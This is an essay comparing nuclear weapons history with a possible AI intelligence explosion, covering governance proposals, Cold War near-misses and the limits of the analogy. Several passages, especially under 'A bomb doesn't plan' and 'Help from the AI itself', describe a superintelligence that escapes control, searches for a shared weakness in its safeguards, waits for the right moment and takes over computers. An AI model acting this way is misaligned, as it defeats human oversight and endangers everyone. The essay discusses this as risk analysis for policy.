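*Pacing the Frontier* states that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Its first signatories in July included chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). The employees who signed it wanted help developing these tools, not an immediate slowdown, which is close to what Baker had advised three years earlier. Company leaders also increasingly accepted that a slowdown might be necessary, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

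The US government already had some power to intervene. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. These measures affected who could use finished models, but did not stop a company from training a stronger model or using it in its own research.

Amodei's plan would cover that earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes a law requiring frontier labs to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training, and companies would have to observe his 60-to-90-day wait. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since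 a small competitor would find the requirements harder to meet than Anthropic would. But the inspections could still be useful, and evaluators with legal powers would be much better placed to carry them out than evaluators who are there by invitation.

An American law would not bind China, but it could help towards a treaty, because American inspectors would learn how to inspect and the United States would have something to offer in return for inspections abroad. With nuclear weapons, governments owned the bombs, so they could trade them away without first passing a law to find out what they had.

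Britain has started by seeking an international agreement. In a statement of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of dangers and accidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Countries could sign a statement of principles much sooner than a treaty with inspections, but they could also break it more easily. "Control" would also need a definition, because otherwise a company whose staff approve whatever an AI recommends could say that humans are in control.

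Any of these plans would need Chinese support. In November the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

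An essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and Stalin's diplomats also spoke in favour of banning the bomb. But Boudreaux and colleagues think an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like, and Chinese officials and American executives have made a start towards that by describing the danger in similar terms. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but he did not say what they would be.

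### Does agreement need a disaster first?

Governments agreed to the main nuclear treaties after two cities had been destroyed, and mostly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If AI follows the same pattern, an agreement might come too late, because a disaster with superintelligence might leave nobody to negotiate. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that future technologies may not demonstrate their danger so visibly before people have to control them.

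A major disaster does not always lead to a lasting agreement, and smaller shocks have sometimes achieved more. Hiroshima was a disaster that everyone could see, but the serious attempt at international control that followed lasted only about sixteen months. In 1954, fallout from the Castle Bravo test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and within weeks India's prime minister called for an end to testing. Public fear of fallout contributed a good deal to the ban that followed nine years later. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, before it had produced a bomb, led to stronger inspections.

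Governments have also banned some uses of nuclear weapons before anyone tried them. In 1959 they banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and in 1967 they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. These promises were easy to make because no country had much use for what it was giving up. Nobody has superintelligence yet either, but the largest companies in the world are trying to build it.

A limited accident or a frightening test result may therefore be the most realistic occasion for an agreement. It would have to be alarming enough to change minds in both Washington and Beijing, and early enough to leave time to act. In a takeoff lasting a few months, governments could not spend nine years getting from the scare to the treaty. They would need to have the chip records, inspection methods and a draft text ready beforehand.

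## Did the world survive nuclear weapons by design or by luck?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although the world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s. Humanity has survived the nuclear transition so far, in the sense that it still exists and can still steer its future. But survival doesn't prove that the danger was small, since most people who play Russian roulette once also survive. The nuclear record is a useful guide to an intelligence explosion only if people made the danger small, and not if they survived a large danger by luck.

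*Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace* (Knopf, 2024) lists the usual explanations for the absence of nuclear war: deterrence, the weapons' lack of military usefulness, a taboo against using them, and luck. The first three explain why leaders did not choose a nuclear war, but they do much less to explain why none began by mistake, which looked possible several times.

### The submarine B-59

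On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy hunted them during the missile crisis without knowing about the torpedoes. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, the captains had oral orders to use the torpedoes if an American attack breached their hulls. The Americans planned to drop small explosive charges to signal the submarines to surface. They sent Moscow a description of the signal, but the Soviet commanders later said they never received the description.

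Later evidence puts the most dangerous moment on the surface, after the submarine B-59 came up on the night of 27 October to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and guns firing. The National Security Archive (2022) reports that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, and called for an urgent dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's account, as summarised by Peace News, the signal was an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. In the popular version of the story, Savitsky wanted to fire the torpedo while B-59 was still under water, and Arkhipov refused to agree.

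Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Some of this remains uncertain, because the men who described the order did not witness the exchange on the tower. In his only public account, a talk in 1997, Arkhipov mentioned neither the order nor his own part in stopping it. Nobody knows whether one nuclear torpedo would have led to a general war. During the crisis, President Kennedy put the risk of war at "between one in three and even", according to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016).

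### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that checked such warnings. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a false alarm. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

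Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but it is probably an overstatement to say that he saved the world. Soviet plans called for retaliation after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, and several levels of command stood between Petrov and any launch. Chatham House, a policy institute, claims only that he averted a possible "preliminary command", which would have readied the forces to receive a launch order. Officers above him might also have spotted the error, but they would have had half an hour at most, in a month when Soviet leaders feared that an upcoming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

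### The bombs at Goldsboro

A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961 and released two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. One behaved much as it would have over a target. Its parachute opened, its batteries started, and it sent a signal to fire when it hit the ground. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' safety, analysed the accident and found that the other three safety mechanisms had given no protection (Los Angeles Times, *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes*, 2013). One did not work in the air, and the break-up had defeated the other two.

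*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an engineer in an internal Sandia film, who says that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed" and others could say that every switch but one had operated. According to the film, the kind of switch that had not operated had moved by accident in some thirty other incidents.

The switch was the one safeguard that held on the first bomb, but the crash undid it on the second. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a report from the month after the crash, which found that the impact had turned the second bomb's switch to "armed". That bomb was still not close to exploding, because the impact had also damaged the switch's contacts, and because its parachute had not opened, so its high-voltage battery never started.

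A Sandia study had warned two years earlier that people might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a nuclear war.

### Deterrence, safeguards and individuals

Supporters of deterrence believe that nuclear weapons discourage escalation at every level, because everyone fears where it could lead. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer calling them "the ultimate deterrent". On this view, Arkhipov and Petrov were cautious because they knew what a nuclear war would mean. Safeguards also deserve some credit. Petrov had his job because the Soviet system required someone to check the warnings, and the Goldsboro bomb had several safety devices because its designers expected that some might fail.

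*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) examines 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 and concludes that the world has been lucky. It finds that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying the rules, which suggests that the world's survival was not simply due to well-designed rules.

Luck is easiest to see on B-59. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade but could sail on only one of its four boats, and he had time to act because a man was blocking the stairs. The escape at Goldsboro owed more to design, which succeeded narrowly, but deterrence had also helped cause that accident. Arms Control Wonk (2013) explains that the Pentagon kept armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

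How much luck it took depends on how close these calls were. If each of the 13 cases had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through them all was about 25 per cent (0.9¹³). If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was about 88 per cent. Nobody can measure these chances, and the list is unreliable. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that governments still keep some cases secret, so the real number of close calls is presumably higher. But people also tend to exaggerate stories of near disaster, as they have with Petrov's.

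### What can eighty years without a nuclear war tell us?

The record as a whole provides another way to estimate the risk. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and someone begins by thinking that three possible values are equally likely:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Belief before seeing the record | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 63% |
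| 1% | 45% | 33% | 31% |
| 3% | 9% | 33% | 6% |

The last column is each starting belief multiplied by the chance of 80 years without nuclear war, scaled so that the column adds up to 100 per cent. The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 3 per cent, but it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one. These final beliefs still imply a 27 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years.

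The real risk has varied greatly from year to year. If Kennedy's lower figure of one in three was right, October 1962 alone carried as much risk as 80 years at 0.5 per cent a year.

It is also hard to learn from survival because only survivors can look back. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone who examined the record after 80 years would find no war in it, whether the yearly risk had been 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent. Some people conclude that survival would then be no evidence that the risk was low. Others reply that a prisoner whom a firing squad misses could never have observed a fatal shot, but still has good reason to suspect that the squad meant to miss.

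This dispute matters less for nuclear war than for superintelligence. Stigler cites estimates that a war between the superpowers could have killed more than 200 million people, when the world's population was about three billion. Even if famine had killed many more, there would probably have been survivors who knew that deterrence had failed, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control might leave no survivors. Close calls partly avoid this problem because people survive them, so they may be a better guide to the danger than the absence of a catastrophe.

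American officials trusted a clean safety record too much. President Eisenhower heard in a 1958 briefing that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero", less than three years before Goldsboro. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts could not determine how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were enough, because there had not yet been an accidental nuclear explosion. An AI company could make the same mistake about models that have not yet caused a disaster, with a much shorter record to rely on.

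The nuclear transition is not over. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no treaty now caps the largest arsenals. In *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) rejects a count of 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024, but warns that leaders still have to judge in real time which threats are serious. In *Surviving the Unmanageable*, Wheeler and Williams argue that governments can no longer rely on the assumptions behind Cold War crisis management. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for 160 years is only 20 per cent, and humanity is halfway through that period.

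### The twentieth century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Nuclear close calls average more than one a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing the torpedo. Even that may be too long, because Arkhipov recalled that the situation on the tower took a couple of minutes to become clear, which would shrink to about twelve seconds.

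If events moved ten times faster, the danger would come from people not thinking and acting ten times faster too. If they did, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban Missile Crisis, believed that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course with "far more risks".

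A faster transition would reduce the risk from dangers that depend on how long it lasts, such as a bomber that might crash on any day. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through eight years is 92 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for eighty. But if the danger comes from new weapons and the crises they provoke, fitting them all into eight years would leave people just as many to face, with less time to learn from each one before the next.

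People sometimes learned slowly even at the real pace:

| Event | What followed | Time taken | Progress in that time at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline | 8 months | about 7 years' worth |
| False alarm, 1983 | the Soviet Union apparently added a backup satellite with a different view | about a year | about 10 years' worth |
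| Goldsboro, 1961 | the Pentagon stopped flying nuclear bombs on airborne alert | 7 years | 70 years' worth |
| B-59, 1962 | a journalist published the story | 33 years | 330 years' worth |

The Pentagon stopped the flights only after two more crashes, in Spain and Greenland. Secrecy caused the longest delay, because nobody outside the Soviet Union could learn from the incident on the submarine B-59 while the commanders kept it quiet.

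Other safeguards didn't require people to learn over time, because engineers had installed them beforehand. These included the switch at Goldsboro and the design of early American bombs, which kept the nuclear material separate from the explosives until the crew armed the weapon. In the late 1950s the military gave up that separation for sealed bombs that were always ready to use. In a takeoff lasting months, people would depend mostly on safeguards already in place, such as OpenAI's system for halting a job within 35 seconds, and would face similar pressure to give them up for speed.

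### What if bombs had been easy to make?

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines Leo Szilard discovering that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them what to hide. A government could ban nuclear physics, but curious students would work out why. By the time it tried to confiscate glass and batteries, extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, civilisation survives by abandoning its cities and electricity and submitting to constant surveillance.

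Nuclear bombs are expensive because plutonium and enriched uranium are so hard to make. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy of a kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, but the treaties could work only because there was a rare material to control.

The risk of nuclear use rises with the number of owners. If each of nine owners had a 0.1 per cent chance of using a bomb in any year, the combined risk would be about 0.9 per cent a year. With a thousand such owners, it would be 63 per cent. Deterrence would also fail against owners who did not mind dying or whom nobody could identify.

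Nielsen rejects the argument that easy weapons of this kind can't exist because somebody would have stumbled on one by now and killed everyone. He replies that chance explores only a tiny share of the ways to arrange matter, whereas people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones deliberately. The economist Robin Hanson raises a better objection. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. Bostrom leaves open whether an invention as dangerous as easy nuclear bombs remains to be found.

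For AI, the closest equivalent to plutonium is the large stock of advanced chips that a company needs to train a frontier model. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that better algorithms shrink this requirement by about a factor of three each year. The cost of running a model has fallen even faster. In less than three years, the price of processing a million tokens, or pieces of text, with a model roughly as capable as a leading one from late 2022 fell from $20 to about four cents.

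The first superintelligence may therefore be as hard to build as a real atomic bomb, while later ones become easier to build, more like the bomb Bostrom imagined. For a limited period, only a few developers could build such a system, and an intelligence explosion would shorten that period. Governments might use it, and the help of the first systems, to develop defences against later ones. But a shortage of chips only limits the number of developers, and does not protect people if the first one loses control.

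## Where does the comparison break down, and what can it still teach?

Nothing in the history of nuclear weapons resembles losing control of an AI. An atomic bomb may explode by accident or because somebody decides to use it, but it has no goals. A superintelligence might have goals of its own and plan ways around the people trying to stop it. AI also differs from the bomb in how useful it is, who owns it and how much it alarms people. Critics think these differences make the comparison misleading.

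### A bomb doesn't plan

Engineers protect nuclear weapons with several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. If each of four safeguards fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, all four fail together one time in a hundred million. The danger is far greater if one event can defeat several of them, as happened when the bomber broke up at Goldsboro. An AI trying to get past its safeguards would be worse than an accident, because it could search for a shared weakness and wait for the right moment.

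The methods that restrained nuclear weapons worked by influencing people. Deterrence depends on leaders fearing retaliation, and treaties depend on governments expecting to gain from keeping them. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would fear retaliation or keep a bargain. This difference makes the transition to superintelligence harder to survive, and nuclear history offers little guidance on how to handle it.

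Nuclear history is more useful as a guide to how organisations fail. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that misperception, poor communication and bad incentives drove the Cuban missile crisis more than the bomb did. Similarly, a company with a well-aligned model could still cause a disaster if its staff rushed to deploy it or didn't test it properly.

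### Restraint costs more

Most countries gave up little by not building a bomb, because they could still have nuclear electricity. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, explain that a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or plutonium extracted from its used fuel. Governments can therefore permit power stations and forbid the steps that lead to a weapon. AI has no such dividing line, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

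In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz (2025) argues that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This is a good objection to treating all AI like plutonium, but it has less force against an agreement aimed only at preventing an intelligence explosion. Such an agreement could restrict the training of much stronger models, or the use of AI to develop them, while letting hospitals and businesses keep the AI they already have and give up only the improvements.

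Tooze repeats a colleague's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping AI development might, because investors have paid for data centres expecting further progress. The longer they keep investing, the more a halt would cost.

AI's usefulness gives governments more to bargain with. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and access to advanced AI could be worth much more. But Panda thinks it will be hard to find a bargain that suits the countries with advanced AI, those close to having it and those far behind. On balance, AI's usefulness makes restraint harder, particularly for whoever is ahead.

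### Who gives the order?

In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss AI and nuclear risk. Several of them argued that comparisons with the Manhattan Project obscure who is building AI. The US government can't manage the danger through centralised secrecy or direct control, because most of the work happens outside government.

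Gibbons thinks earlier writers neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. One of her examples of the framing comes from Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She wants to give the government time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which a crash programme to build it faster would not do.

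Gibbons finds the comparison partly useful for command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she thinks the heads of frontier labs hold a similarly dangerous amount of individual power. A launch could kill millions of people within half an hour. A released model might also harm millions eventually, but only once people used it for something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article that finds "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear case, where no government has ever given the public a weapon to use and improve.

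But an intelligence explosion wouldn't need a public release. The decisive order might be to let AI run a company's research without human help, and customers might never hear about it. Gibbons's concern about sole authority applies at least as strongly to that decision. Some nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. AI companies could adopt a similar rule for automating research, much as OpenAI already lets its senior leaders veto training runs.

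Private ownership makes a survivable transition harder in one way, because competitors and investors push each company to continue. But it also gives governments some tools that did not apply to a secret wartime project. People can sue a company for the harm it causes, and a legislature can require it to assess risks before training a model. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that this domestic work is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that governments should start with it.

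### No Hiroshima

After August 1945 nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do to a city, but experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may spread more gradually, as electricity and aviation did.

The first superintelligence could be even harder to recognise than the first Soviet nuclear test. American aircraft detected radioactive particles from that test in 1949, yet analysts disagreed about whether they came from a weapon or an accident. Well after that, President Truman apparently still doubted that the Soviets had the bomb.

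Panda's gradual scenario is compatible with an intelligence explosion. Electricity could not transform manufacturing until factories had installed new equipment, but AI can speed up AI research before anyone outside the lab adopts it. Daily life might therefore change slowly while a company's internal AI systems improved very quickly.

Without a shared shock, governments will find it harder to agree on restraint that requires sacrifice. But a frightening demonstration of AI might persuade some of them to race instead, as Hiroshima persuaded Stalin.

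### Help from the AI itself

A trustworthy superintelligence could find flaws in other AI systems, design better inspections or work out how to defend against a new weapon, whereas a bomb can't help people make other bombs safer. Of all the differences between the two technologies, this one most improves humanity's chances of survival.

Nuclear engineers developed some safety technology that rivals had reason to share. One example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. Klyman and Piliero say that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each country was safer if nobody could use the other's weapons without permission. They quote the former US security official Jason Matheny, who wants an equivalent for AI that countries would be glad for their competitors to use.

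Hatz reviews a study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that countries need a lot of trust to share complex safety technology because explaining it may expose sensitive information. AI might help by designing methods that reveal less.

Any such help depends on the same ability that makes a superintelligence dangerous. An AI that could secure the world's computers could probably also take them over, and its goals would determine which it did. The range of possible outcomes is therefore wider than it was for the bomb.

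### Does the comparison need to be close?

Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear weapons differ greatly, but argues that many critics misunderstand what researchers use the comparison for. In the 43 studies she reviewed, the comparison often provides concepts, warnings or bold ideas that don't require the two technologies to be alike.

Deterrence is one of those concepts. Another study combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race, where coming first matters a great deal. It finds that investing in safety can sometimes increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Hatz's defence is strongest here, because researchers can borrow from nuclear theory and change whatever doesn't fit.

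She also thinks the history makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In 1946, American officials seriously considered giving an international body control of the world's uranium, so a similar proposal for computing power is not obviously absurd. But the same history makes a Manhattan Project for AI seem more reasonable too, and it doesn't show which of these policies are wise.

### When does a warning apply?

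Warnings from nuclear history need more care, because they are claims about what is likely to happen. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that there is only one case to learn from, and Ord notes that nobody can observe what would have happened if people had acted differently. The problem is worse for questions about controlling the bomb than for questions about how quickly countries acquired it, because Ord could compare five countries that acquired it but the world made only one first attempt to control it.

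For a rough estimate of how much one failure should change someone's mind, suppose they have no idea how often governments fail to prevent an arms race over a powerful new technology, and treat every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. They should start by putting the probability of failure at 50 per cent. After one failure, they should raise the probability that the next attempt will fail to about 67 per cent. If there is only an even chance that AI resembles nuclear weapons in the relevant way, the figure for AI is about 58 per cent, only slightly higher than the starting 50.

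A single case can still prove that something is possible. Castle Bravo showed that excellent physicists can overlook an important reaction, and the Manhattan Project showed that a country can keep racing after its rival has dropped out. Both are good reasons to take precautions, even though they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

To judge whether a failure in nuclear history is a warning for AI, people need to know what caused it. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme because they checked only declared sites. This warning applies even more strongly to AI, because secret computing is harder to detect. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. No country has such a monopoly in AI, so the plan's failure is weaker evidence against an AI treaty.

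People who don't explain why events happened can find a warning in nuclear history against almost any policy. An opponent of secrecy can point to the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, while a supporter can reply that open publication in 1939 helped start the German bomb project. Both are right about the history, but neither example is enough to decide what an AI company should publish.

Reassuring lessons are even harder to apply. Humanity's survival of nuclear weapons is a reason to expect it to survive AI only if whatever kept people safe the first time is also present the second time. Panda notes that experts still disagree about deterrence, the effects of more countries getting the bomb, and whether leaders can control escalation. Some of the experts who shaped these debates also had interests of their own. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses a book by historian Benjamin Wilson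 about Cold War scientists who advised the government and campaigned publicly for arms control while working privately for weapons makers.

### Other comparisons for other problems

Klyman and Piliero mention a collection of 55 analogies for AI and recommend drawing on several. Biotechnology is a better guide than nuclear weapons to how AI can be copied and spread. A pathogen can multiply after it leaves a laboratory, and a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In both cases the best time to act is before release. Klyman and Piliero suggest that AI companies assess risks in advance, as scientists do for dangerous biological research. But biotechnology is a poor model for checking on rivals, because no international agency inspects laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention.

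Countries that won't give up a technology can still agree to limit how they use it. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but agreed to restrict dangerous manoeuvres and give notice of them. Klyman and Piliero propose that countries also notify one another before large training runs. They recommend the Outer Space Treaty as another model, because it makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

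Some alternatives stay closer to nuclear history. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, compares AI with nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. It warns that comparing AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. An OpenAI paper on international security suggests that the closest precedent may be the early Cold War, when many powerful technologies arrived together. Both comparisons fit AI's varied effects on society better than the bomb does, but they are less useful for an intelligence explosion because neither includes a technology that improves its own successors.

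| | Nuclear weapons | Intelligence explosion | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likenesses** | | | |
| Feedback | fissions cause more fissions | AI improvements may cause more improvements | speed |
| Rivalry | fear of Germany, then of the Soviet Union | fear of other companies and countries | speed, survival |
| Scarce input | enriched uranium or plutonium | advanced chips, though fewer as algorithms improve | secrecy, survival |
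| **Differences** | | | |
| Goals | none | possibly its own | survival |
| Usefulness | mainly deterrence | valuable to almost everyone | speed, survival |
| Ownership | governments | mostly private companies | secrecy, survival |
| Copying | each bomb needs new material | a copy needs only computers to run it | secrecy, survival |
| Public alarm | Hiroshima | no comparable event | survival |
| Help with its own dangers | none | potentially great, if people can trust it | survival |
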